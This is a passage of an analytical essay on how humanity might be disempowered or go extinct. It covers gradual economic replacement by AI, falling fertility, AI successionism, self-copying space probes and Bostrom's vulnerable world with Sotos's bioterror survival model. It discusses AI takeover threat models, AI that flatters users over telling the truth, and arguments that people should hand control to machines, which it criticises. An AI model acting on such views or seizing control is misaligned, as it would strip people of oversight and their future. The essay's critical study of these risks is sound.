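Off-world industry could also outgrow the human economy quickly. Starting from one gigawatt, it would need between 14 and 15 doublings to match the 20 trillion watts humanity now uses. That would take about 15 years at the pace NASA's planners hoped for and about 740 years at the pace of Freitas's factory. People could keep everything they have on Earth and still end up with a negligible share of the total.

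Machines with plenty of sunlight and metal in space would have less reason to compete with people for farmland. But people would depend more and more on the machines' promise to leave the Earth alone, and they would have no way to enforce it.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect people to keep owning the machines, with the heirs of today's most patient AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". They argue that a shortage of workers has so far limited what the rich could gain by accumulating capital, because hammers lose value when there aren't enough people to use them. Full automation would remove that limit. But legal ownership might not mean much at such distances, since an owner on Earth who sent an order to the Andromeda galaxy would wait five million years for a reply.

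### Owners, voters and loyal machines

Tom Davidson makes the ownership objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition among easily copied machines could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Davidson therefore thinks it more likely that a few people would end up with nearly all the power. That would be terrible for most people, but humans would still make the decisions, so machines wouldn't have replaced them.

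Defenders of the thesis reply that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control or a share of new wealth. British officials collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. England's landowners had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), accepts that humanity could live off its capital but doesn't expect this to happen by default in a competitive AI economy.

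These examples support the thesis less than they seem to. One commenter on Davidson's post points out that kings lost power through rebellions and beheadings, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one. The landowners lost influence but didn't starve. Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep collecting a small rent forever.

Voters could also intervene. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes companies run by AI and owned by people, a plan that relies on citizens keeping the power to vote and to regulate AI. Duvenaud doubts that governments could do what voters wanted while competing with one another. If many people were out of work and free to protest all day, a government might restrict protest to survive, and it would no longer need to let people move about freely to do their jobs.

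Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual replacement include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, as though society would put up no serious opposition. He expects the mere anticipation of advanced AI to cause upheaval. His objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. Resistance would work best early, while strikes can still do economic damage, so a lot depends on whether people notice the danger before they lose that leverage.

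Davidson also expects AI systems that serve their users to warn them. The leaders of a few governments and companies could ask an honest superintelligence where their policies were heading, and then agree to change course. Kulveit replies that a company or government would have built such an AI, so it would serve that institution's interests rather than act as someone's personal representative. Davidson describes a scenario in which people choose AI that flatters them over AI that tells the truth, but guesses that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

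So far, the evidence on whether people hand over their judgement to AI comes from individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases in which it might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Some users later regretted sending romantic messages that Claude had written.

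Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm. This gives some support to Davidson's scenario, because companies profit from what users like. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the trend comes only from users who gave feedback, and the mix of those users may have changed. The study doesn't show whether governments or employers need people less.

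*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats humanity's loss of influence and its extinction as separate outcomes, and counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction could follow a loss of influence, because people need a lot of land and energy. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance of extinction by a gradual route, through pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three.

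High prices alone wouldn't kill subsistence farmers or isolated groups that never use markets. Machines would also have to take their land or make the planet unliveable, for instance with waste heat. But machines could easily expand into space in this scenario, since it assumes they already run the whole economy.

### A thousand years of falling births

People might also die out by having too few children. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes that humanity will probably end this way, and that this may be the Great Filter. The world's fertility rate, the average number of children per woman, fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, because some children die before they can become parents. The United Nations forecasts 1.8 in 2100, but Dougan expects 1.5, falling later to about 1.35.

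At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is about two thirds the size of the one before. Starting from 8.2 billion people, the population after n generations is

N = 8.2 billion × (1.4 / 2.1)ⁿ

After 34 generations, the population would be about 8,400. At 30 years per generation, it would fall below 10,000 in roughly a thousand years. Dougan's own forecast is that it will reach 10,000 in 3002.

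Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, put extinction much earlier, in 2394. The number of young children per adult of childbearing age fell by 7.5 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and they assume it will keep falling by the same percentage every five years. After two centuries, women would have about 0.1 children each on average. Five years of data do not support extending the trend that far. They calculate that even if births had stopped in 2024, the last people would not die until 2134.

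Dougan's arithmetic is sound but treats humanity as a single group. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to communities where women have three children each, and the children stay and do the same. Those communities would grow by 43 per cent per generation while everyone else declined. After nine generations, or about 270 years, they would make up half the population. The total population would fall to around 420 million and then rise.

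This works only if at least 70 per cent of the children stay, or 35 per cent if women have six children each. Duvenaud says the higher birth rate of the Amish, a religious community in North America, hardly matters over 50 or even 100 years, but the decline Dougan describes takes ten times as long.

Dougan replies that no advanced economy has ever reversed a falling fertility trend. He rejects the idea that births would recover as life gets harder, because machines would keep people comfortable. But the recovery described above doesn't require anyone to change their habits. Fertility is still 4.4 births per woman in sub-Saharan Africa, and although it is falling there too, extinction would require every community on Earth to stay below replacement for centuries. Dougan also expects people to reject cloning and other artificial ways of raising the population, but extinction would require everyone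 to reject them.

A long population decline could still contribute to replacement. With fewer workers, employers would have more reason to automate, and a smaller population would have less influence as voters and customers.

### Whether the machines would stop

Dougan predicts that machines "will cease to operate" when the last human dies, because nobody will need them. He thinks they will never become conscious and so will always remain tools. He argues that if machines could become conscious, we would see them colonising the universe, and we don't.

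Machines don't need to be conscious to keep running. A solar-powered pump keeps working after its owner dies, and a factory that could repair and copy itself would keep following its last instructions. We see no signs of alien civilisations, but this is weak evidence about machine consciousness because it may only mean that civilisations are rare.

Today's machines would stop without people, but a society short of workers for a thousand years would have good reason to build machines that could maintain themselves. Whether those machines spread into space would depend on their instructions. A system told only to look after the elderly might have nothing left to do once people were gone, while one told to keep a mining company growing could carry on. Even Freitas's slow factory would finish its first starship in a thousand years, about as long as the population would take to fall to 10,000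 in Dougan's decline.

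## Handing the future to machines on purpose

Some people, whom critics and journalists call AI successionists, want machines to replace humanity. They think AI is humanity's rightful heir, and the most radical would accept human extinction. In the scenarios described so far, machines take over because people can't stop them or don't notice in time. Successionists would hand over control deliberately, and many hope the machines will spread across the universe.

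### Who the advocates are

Moravec went from predicting that machines would replace people to recommending it. In *Mind Children* he expected machines to carry on human culture without people, which would leave our DNA "out of a job". *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of the later *Robot*, describes intelligent machines as humanity's children and its best hope for a long-term future. He advises people to give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". People could create "tame" superintelligences to keep them in comfortable retirement for a while, but the future would belong to "wild" machines, which would colonise space.

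Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 2025. In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) urged people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He sees designed minds as the fourth great stage of the universe, after stars, planets and life. In a talk in Singapore reported by NUS News, he called the outcome an "unalloyed good" but thought superintelligent agents were still several decades away.

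Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur and AI market researcher, wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people "would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide the future of life, according to a Wired article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. An AI that merely won a war against humanity wouldn't meet this standard. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended his symposium in New York in September 2025. One researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

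The views of Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, are known mainly from other people's accounts. Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that Page had said human extinction would be fine if AI survived, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk also said Page had called him a "specieist" for preferring humans, and that OpenAI existed because of that insult. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and had an interest in telling its history this way. The book *Life 3.0* gives a milder version, in which Page calls digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* adds that Page expected a good outcome if people let digital minds be free, a hopeful prediction that someone could make without being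 indifferent to extinction.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks the few people who hold such views occupy "stations of great influence", according to a Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit suggests that the idea might spread because thinking about the risks of AI is painful, and an ideology that presents replacement as heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. Even if that is why people accept the idea, it could still be right.

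### Whether machines are our children

Parents usually accept that their children will outlive them and hold strange opinions. Sutton thinks people should feel the same way about AI. He asked the Journal's writer whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel reasonably objected that kinship doesn't make it safe to hand over power. The Nazis were human, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would be right to worry. Parents can't plan their children's lives, but they try to make them honest and unwilling to do harm. Patel wants people to do the same for AI, though nobody yet has a reliable way to do this.

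The analogy also leaves out other people's families. A couple who have a child don't prevent their neighbours from having grandchildren, but a developer whose AI replaced humanity would prevent everyone from having them. Sutton himself says that whether to regard AI systems as our offspring is "our choice". If so, a person who chooses not to has made no mistake, and the family relationship can't oblige anyone to step aside.

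In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton made a stronger argument, that it would be unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. This would be a serious concern if the systems had feelings. But people could address it by giving such systems rights, or by not building them, without giving them the whole future.

### Whether intelligence matters more than species

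With his insult, Page compared a preference for humans to racism. If a machine could suffer exactly as a person does, it is hard to see why its suffering should count for less because it has a different body. Successionists have a strong argument on this point. But equal worth doesn't give anyone a right to take another's place, just as a stranger has no right to a homeowner's house even though their lives are worth the same.

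Successionists often also need to claim that machines would be worth more than people. Sutton told the Journal that humans are the most interesting part of the universe for now, but that he could accept their extinction "if it was really true that we were holding the universe back". But if being more intelligent or more interesting gave a being a stronger claim to exist, some humans would have a stronger claim than others, and few people think a brilliant physicist has more right to live than a dull one.

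Some critics simply prefer their own kind, as parents prefer their own children, and see no need to justify it further. They don't claim that humans are better by any impartial standard. This preference is a reasonable ground for refusing to be replaced, but people have often used it to excuse cruelty to outsiders, and it would not justify mistreating conscious machines.

Greater intelligence also might not make the heirs last longer. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that humans haven't existed long enough to show that general intelligence helps a species survive on evolutionary timescales, and that even a well-aligned AI would share any weakness that comes with such intelligence. The argument rests on a single species that hasn't died out, so it supports doubt about whether intelligence helps survival more than it supports a prediction of extinction. Machines with copies on many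 worlds would also be safe from some disasters that could end a species on one planet.

### From "will happen" to "should happen"

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
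4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last are open to doubt. Countries have sometimes restrained themselves without a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI would be much harder to give up, since those chemicals had affordable substitutes and gave nobody military power. As for the last step, the smartest people seldom run countries, because power also depends on wealth, weapons, law and the loyalty of others. A superintelligence might acquire all of these, but that needs a separate argument.

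Sutton concludes only that power will pass to AI or to "augmented humans", which could include people who had improved their own minds with technology. So even if all four steps of his argument hold, they don't establish that machines will replace humanity.

Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. Death is inevitable, and doctors still try to postpone it. Certainty about succession would at most be a reason to prepare for it, such as by trying to give the machines decent values. Successionists who urge people to help it along also weaken their claim that it is inevitable, because help matters only if the outcome isn't already settled.

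Sutton is more careful than his slogans suggest. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and that any change should be voluntary. He recommends optimism partly because he thinks humanity's record is poor. Patel replied that many Russians before 1917 had good reason to want change, but should have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks were offering. Sutton also thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go the way one wants, since other people want different futures. But building a superintelligence and letting it take charge would also impose a future on everyone.

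### Carrying life to the stars

Some successionists conclude that only machines can preserve what is valuable on Earth, because machines are much better suited than people to long journeys through space. Faggella compares consciousness to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity to a torch that carries it. He suggests that if AI could carry the flame further, we should let it.

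Similar arguments appear in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind people's views on AI risk. One is that machines could carry Earth's life and humanity's legacy to other worlds even if biological humans died. Another is a proposal for AI-led missions to store human knowledge and DNA in space as a time capsule.

But machines could carry life into space without replacing humanity. The same probe could take instructions for rebuilding human bodies, as the physicist Jay Olson imagines in an essay for the magazine Aeon. This is very speculative, because nobody knows how to build a person from stored data or raise children without adults, but a conscious machine civilisation is very speculative too. Sending the probe also would not require people on Earth to give up control.

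Simulations that predict a galaxy full of machines are inconclusive. In the main case of *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, AI dominates the Milky Way 48 per cent of the time, biological intelligence 16 per cent, and neither 36 per cent. But much of AI's success comes from the scoring rule, which counts AI as dominant whenever both kinds are present, on the assumption that AI spreads faster. In another run, biological civilisations last as long as AI and are about 100 times as numerous, yet AI still dominates 48 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent for biology.

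Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, defend a more modest plan. They think humans have absolute intrinsic value and should be preserved. But if climate change or an incurable virus brought humanity close to extinction, an artificial successor could preserve some of what had made people valuable. The plan is a form of insurance that doesn't require anyone to welcome extinction. It would work best against a plague that harmed people but not machines. A hostile superintelligence would probably take the successor's computers for its own use. Planning for a successor could also make people give up too early on saving themselves.

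### Whether anyone would be there

The flame argument fails if machines can't be conscious. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a future full of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Machines in such a future could write poems about joy and fill the galaxy with cities without experiencing anything.

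Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), and most thought it very likely that computers could in principle have conscious experiences. But that doesn't show that any particular machine has them. An AI that has learned from human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any, so what it says about them is weak evidence. If humanity handed the future to machines that had no experiences, the mistake would be very hard to correct, because the people who might have noticed it would be gone or powerless.

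Conscious successors might still value nothing we would recognise as good. They might have no use for friendship, beauty or curiosity, and spend billions of years perfecting something that seems pointless to us. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, makes recognisability a basic moral principle in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. He asks what murder would mean to a digital mind that can copy itself without limit. As minds become less like ours, he argues, our moral judgements stop applying to them.

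This is a good reason for caution, but as a principle it may rule out too much. A medieval monk might barely have recognised today's cities, families and beliefs, but that doesn't make them worthless. Being unable to judge a future also doesn't show that it is bad. Still, a person who can't tell whether a change is good has little reason to make it permanent.

Living people haven't agreed to hand the future to machines. Sutton's own condition, that the change be voluntary, is very hard to meet when the change affects everyone. Individuals could choose to follow an AI's advice or to have no children. But even if a large majority voted to hand over the world, the rest would lose their future against their will.

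Pollsters have mostly asked whether people expect AI to cause extinction, not whether they would accept a successor. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, in which 27 per cent thought extinction from AI was likely but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Giving the danger low priority does not mean consenting to it, and earlier research suggests that most people would object. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States and found that people thought humanity should prevent its own extinction.

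### Two ways to judge a painless handover

Philosophers who study population ethics ask how to compare futures that contain different people. Two of their views lead to very different conclusions about replacing humanity with machines. On the total view, more good lives are better, whoever lives them. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone.

Suppose everyone alive today lives out a comfortable life but has no more children, and machines then fill the galaxy. The alternative is that humanity stays on Earth at its present size for a billion years. If every year is a good one, humanity's future contains

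8.2 billion people × 1 billion years = 8.2 × 10¹⁸ good years.

If the machines are conscious and happy, and each of the galaxy's 100 billion stars supports ten billion of them for the same period, their future contains

100 billion stars × 10 billion minds × 1 billion years = 10³⁰ good years.

On the total view, the handover is about 120 billion times better. But if the machines aren't conscious, their future contains no good years, and the handover loses nearly all the future's value.

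On the person-affecting view, the handover is not bad for anyone in either case, even if it leaves no one in the galaxy. The people alive today lose nothing, provided they don't mind having no descendants. Human children who are never born don't exist to suffer a loss, and neither do happy machines that are never built.

That changes if the handover kills people painlessly in their sleep. If they had an average of 40 good years left, together they would lose 328 billion good years, and nothing the machines enjoyed later could make up for it. On the total view, the same loss is trivial compared with 10³⁰.

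| View and kind of handover | Machines conscious and happy | Machines not conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, people live out their lives | Vastly better than staying | Vastly worse than staying |
| Total view, people die at once | Vastly better than staying | Vastly worse than staying |
| Person-affecting view, people live out their lives | Not bad | Not bad |
| Person-affecting view, people die at once | Very bad | Very bad |

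Each view has a consequence that many people would reject. Under the total view, killing everyone is acceptable if the successors are happy enough, while the person-affecting view implies that there is nothing wrong with a lifeless universe if humanity fades out contentedly. Schubert and colleagues found that people didn't consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone but from which humanity recovered. This suggests that many people think mainly about the deaths, in line with the person-affecting view, and less about the future that would be lost.

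The total view could justify the handover even if we don't know whether the machines would be conscious. With these numbers, a one in 120 billion chance that they would be happy could be enough, if there were no chance that they would be miserable. If misery were just as likely, there would be no expected gain, because a galaxy of suffering would be as bad as a galaxy of happiness would be good. This calculation is a poor basis for an irreversible decision because its result depends so heavily on guesses about tiny probabilities.

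Successionists also tend to leave out a third option, in which machines spread across the galaxy and people keep the Earth. The machines would give up almost nothing, and if they turned out not to be conscious, people on Earth could still live good lives. On the total view, it might be better for the machines to take the Earth as well if they could produce more happiness from its sunlight, but this would add only a tiny fraction to total happiness.

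### Who would press the button

In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson predicts that somebody will launch self-copying probes late this century, most likely a small, secretive group resembling a religious cult. Its funders couldn't expect a financial return, since even a snapshot from the nearest large galaxy would take at least five million years to arrive. But the project could give its members a sense of purpose now, and a place in a story that lasts billions of years. The members would need to be certain of their cause, because they couldn't recall the probes, and they would have reason to expel doubters and hide from governments.

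Even people who wanted to leave the universe untouched might have to launch probes. If their philosophy prevailed for 1,000 years and then lapsed once, a single launch could begin the settlement they opposed. Olson thinks their only lasting protection would be to send guardian probes everywhere first, to stop anyone else from settling.

Some existing groups look a little like this. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions Way of the Future, an attempt begun in 2015 to found a religion that would worship an AI as a god. Guillaume Verdon founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible, which he calls a "meta-religion", according to Vox. But these groups advertise themselves, and Faggella holds symposiums, so they don't yet support Olson's prediction of secrecy.

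The most disturbing part of the essay is about what happens after the launch. A faster probe can overtake one that left earlier. If the first travels at speed v₁ and the second at v₂, both as fractions of light speed, then over a distance of d light years the second makes up

d × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) years.

A probe travelling at 51 per cent of light speed would reach Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away, about 98,000 years sooner than one travelling at 50 per cent. A rival with the faster probe could launch 1,000 years later and overtake the slower one after about 25,500 light years, well under the width of the Milky Way. A group that wanted the universe for its own cause would therefore have a motive to prevent all later launches. Olson fears that the most fanatical groups might leave a "poison pill" to kill everyone on Earth.

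In that case, human extinction and expansion into space would be parts of one plan, and the AI would only be carrying it out. The probes might even rebuild humans elsewhere. Olson admits that nobody knows how likely this is. The group could also build faster probes instead of killing people. If its probes travelled at 99 per cent of light speed, a faster rival could gain at most about 25,000 years on them on the way to Andromeda, though it could gain more over longer distances.

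Olson doubts that a superintelligence would launch probes by accident, because a rule confining it to a small region of space should be easy to write. But training might not produce an AI that follows such a rule.

The project would also be hard to keep secret. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne probes, moving at half the speed of light, would carry about as much energy as humanity now uses in nine months. A small group could hide such a project only if the probes were far lighter, or if the group already controlled a large industry in space. Killing everyone on Earth might take much less equipment than launching the probes.

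## Weapons that anyone could make

No small group today has a weapon that could kill everyone on Earth. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would happen if some future discovery let ordinary people cause mass destruction.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black one so far through luck rather than care.

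### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Researchers later found that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have had one.

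Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently, so that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But other physicists would have gone on publishing unless he told them why they should stop, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but some of the expelled students would have worked out why, and scientists abroad would have made the same discovery.

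Confiscating all the glass and batteries would have been nearly hopeless, though people might have tried it after losing a few cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities, give up electricity and glass, and live with informers and police raids. In his pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb. Survivors would remember how to make one, so the danger would return whenever industry recovered.

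Even in the pessimistic version, some people would survive. The bombs need manufactured parts, so the attacks would die away as industry collapsed, and nobody would have much reason to bomb a remote island. If civilisation could never safely recover, the collapse would still be an existential catastrophe.

### What the hypothesis claims

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes far better at controlling what people and states do. Bostrom calls the present situation the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features:

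- States can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People have very varied motives, and a few of them would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Today, 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion deaths, leaving 7 billion people alive. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology could ever cause extinction. Bostrom sets the threshold this low because he wants to know when drastic countermeasures would be justified. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to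 be confident that it is false.

He describes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | How the devastation happens | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intended | A physics experiment destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone is cautious |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes | Very effective policing in every country |
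| 2a | Powerful states gain from striking first | A nuclear attack that the victim can't answer | Strong global governance |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people each do a little damage | Much worse global warming | Strong global governance |

Experts do make mistakes, so Type 0 is less far-fetched than it sounds. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because they had wrongly assumed that part of the fuel wouldn't react. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, scientists had checked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere alight, and they correctly concluded that it wouldn't.

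A Type 1 technology must make it either very easy to do moderate harm or moderately easy to do extreme harm. Most cities would probably survive if a team of five needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But Bostrom expects that civilisation would last only a few years if the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million (about 8,200 people worldwide) would use such a weapon and that no punishment would deter them.

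Suppose a new technology let an average person kill at least a million people. Bostrom suggests that the number they could kill might be about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Going from a billion to everyone seems much harder than the earlier steps, because a weapon could reach the most isolated people only if it spread by itself or hunted them down.

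### How long civilisation would last

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, estimates how long a civilisation would survive once many people could end it. John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, uses just two quantities. E is the number of people or groups able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, whether through malice, madness or a mistake. The chance that civilisation survives for y years is

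C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

Setting this to one half gives the median survival time:

ln 2 / (E × P) ≈ 0.7 / (E × P) years.

To estimate E, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles about genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. The articles listed about 1.56 million authors' names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. He treats these authors as people who could exploit a dangerous technique that nobody has yet described.

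Nobody knows P, the chance that any one person makes an attempt in a given year, but even a tiny value would make survival time short. If P is 4 in 100 million, 180,000 people would make one attempt every 139 years on average, and the median survival time would be 96 years. The chance of disaster would reach 5 per cent after seven years. This value is close to Bostrom's guess about motives, since between one and two people in a million would make an attempt during a 40-year career.

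Joshua Cooper had made a similar argument in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), which proposes that every civilisation learns to engineer its own biology at about the time it reaches space, and that somebody then uses this knowledge to kill everyone. In the model, as Sotos describes it, a population of 10 billion grows by 2 per cent a year, and each person has a one in 10 million chance each year of releasing a germ that kills about half of everyone. On average, the population takes 8,000 years to fall below 4,000.

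This figure and the 96 years measure different things. Ten billion people with those odds would launch about 1,000 attacks in the first year, which would destroy civilisation almost at once. Attacks would then become rarer because fewer people would be left to launch them. The population would stop falling at a few hundred thousand, when births roughly balanced deaths. Most of the 8,000 years would therefore come after the collapse, and the model assumes that the survivors could still engineer germs. They probably couldn't, so humanity might last much longer than Cooper's figure suggests.

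Sotos suggests that engineered germs could be the Great Filter, but he counts a civilisation as finished when it can no longer communicate with other stars. That is different from extinction, since billions of people could survive the loss of every radio telescope.

### How much the assumptions matter

Sotos assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only a share s of attempts succeeds, the median becomes 0.7 / (E × P × s). The table keeps P at 4 in 100 million and varies E and s.

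| People able to make an attempt | Share of attempts that succeed | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56 million (every author) | All | 11 years |
| 180,000 (five or more articles) | All | 96 years |
| 180,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 96,000 years |
| 180 | All | 96,000 years |
| 180 | 1 in 1,000 | 96 million years |

If the success rate were one in 1,000, the formula's estimate would rise from a century to almost 100,000 years. Nobody can say whether that rate is too high or too low, because the weapon doesn't exist. The formula shows which numbers matter, but it can't support a forecast of a century.

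The number of capable people is just as uncertain. A person can write five articles about genetic techniques without knowing how to make a weapon, let alone how to spread one around the world. Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer artificial organisms. He defines E as the number of people who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale, which makes E only about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia.

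A low success rate offers less protection if the number of people able to make an attempt keeps growing. Sotos gives a formula for this case, in which that number, E, grows by a fixed percentage each year. At 2 per cent a year, the median of 96 years falls to 54. The median of 96,000 years falls to about 380, by which time some 350 million people would be able to make an attempt. Sotos warns that such growth soon becomes unrealistic, but AI that gave untrained people expert help could make the early growth much faster.

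He also assumes that people act independently, but one attack might inspire others or frighten governments into preventing them. Attempts might also all fail for the same reason. If the weapon turned out to be impossible, for example, more attempts would not increase the danger.

Many plots would also need several people. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, find it almost certain that a few of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity. But one person would find this much harder than a group would, and the group's members would have to share the motive. They identify three beliefs that might unite such a group: that a corrupt world must die so that a better one can begin, that nature would be better off without people, or that ending all life is the only way to end suffering. They found no violent group that had openly adopted the belief about suffering.

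Some of these beliefs would also limit a group's choice of weapon. An environmental group called RISE wanted to kill nearly everyone and then repopulate the Earth with its own members, so it had no use for a weapon that would make the planet uninhabitable. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists could in theory destroy humanity but are extremely unlikely to do so in the near to medium term.

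Finally, Sotos assumes that defence never catches up. He argues that attackers could choose among a vast number of possible germs, each requiring its own remedy, and that governments would have to detect the germ, then make and distribute billions of doses in time. This is a strong objection to relying on vaccines, but a weaker one to relying on clean air, protective masks and isolated refuges, which work without anyone knowing which germ is coming. A defence also doesn't have to save everyone to prevent extinction.

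### What Aum Shinrikyo managed to do

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented case of a wealthy group that tried to kill on a huge scale. It began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers would prevent an apocalypse, later that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

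Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive known programme of any non-state group. The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the programme's leader had done doctoral research in virology. It tried repeatedly to spread biological agents in the early 1990s but apparently harmed nobody. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

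The cult did more harm with the nerve agent sarin. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, reports that a 1994 attack in the city of Matsumoto killed 8 people, and that the March 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 and injured more than 5,800. A fourteenth victim of the subway attack died in 2020, according to Kuwait Times' *Japan victims voice fears 30 years after sarin subway attack*. The cult had thousands of members and an apocalyptic aim, but its two worst attacks killed 22 people in total.

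Bleek thinks the cult lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing something rather than reading about it. It also faced so many obstacles that overcoming any one would probably not have been enough. But much of the failure came from its own bungling, and a later group might be more competent. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is a study of the cult based on insiders' accounts. When the think tank CNAS (2011) released the first edition, it quoted a comparison with Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

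The case shows that money and determination aren't enough, but it shows less about the trained specialists Sotos counts, who have the practical skill the cult lacked. Bleek knows of only one other non-state attempt to make and spread such weapons, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American military laboratory had sent them. He had the expertise, but sending a few letters is very different from trying to kill everyone.

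States have also held back. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) examines why nobody has admitted to a large biological attack since the Second World War. States that built such weapons rarely worked out clear plans for using them. This suggests the weapons were less useful in war than their reputation implied, but someone who wanted only to destroy wouldn't care about that.

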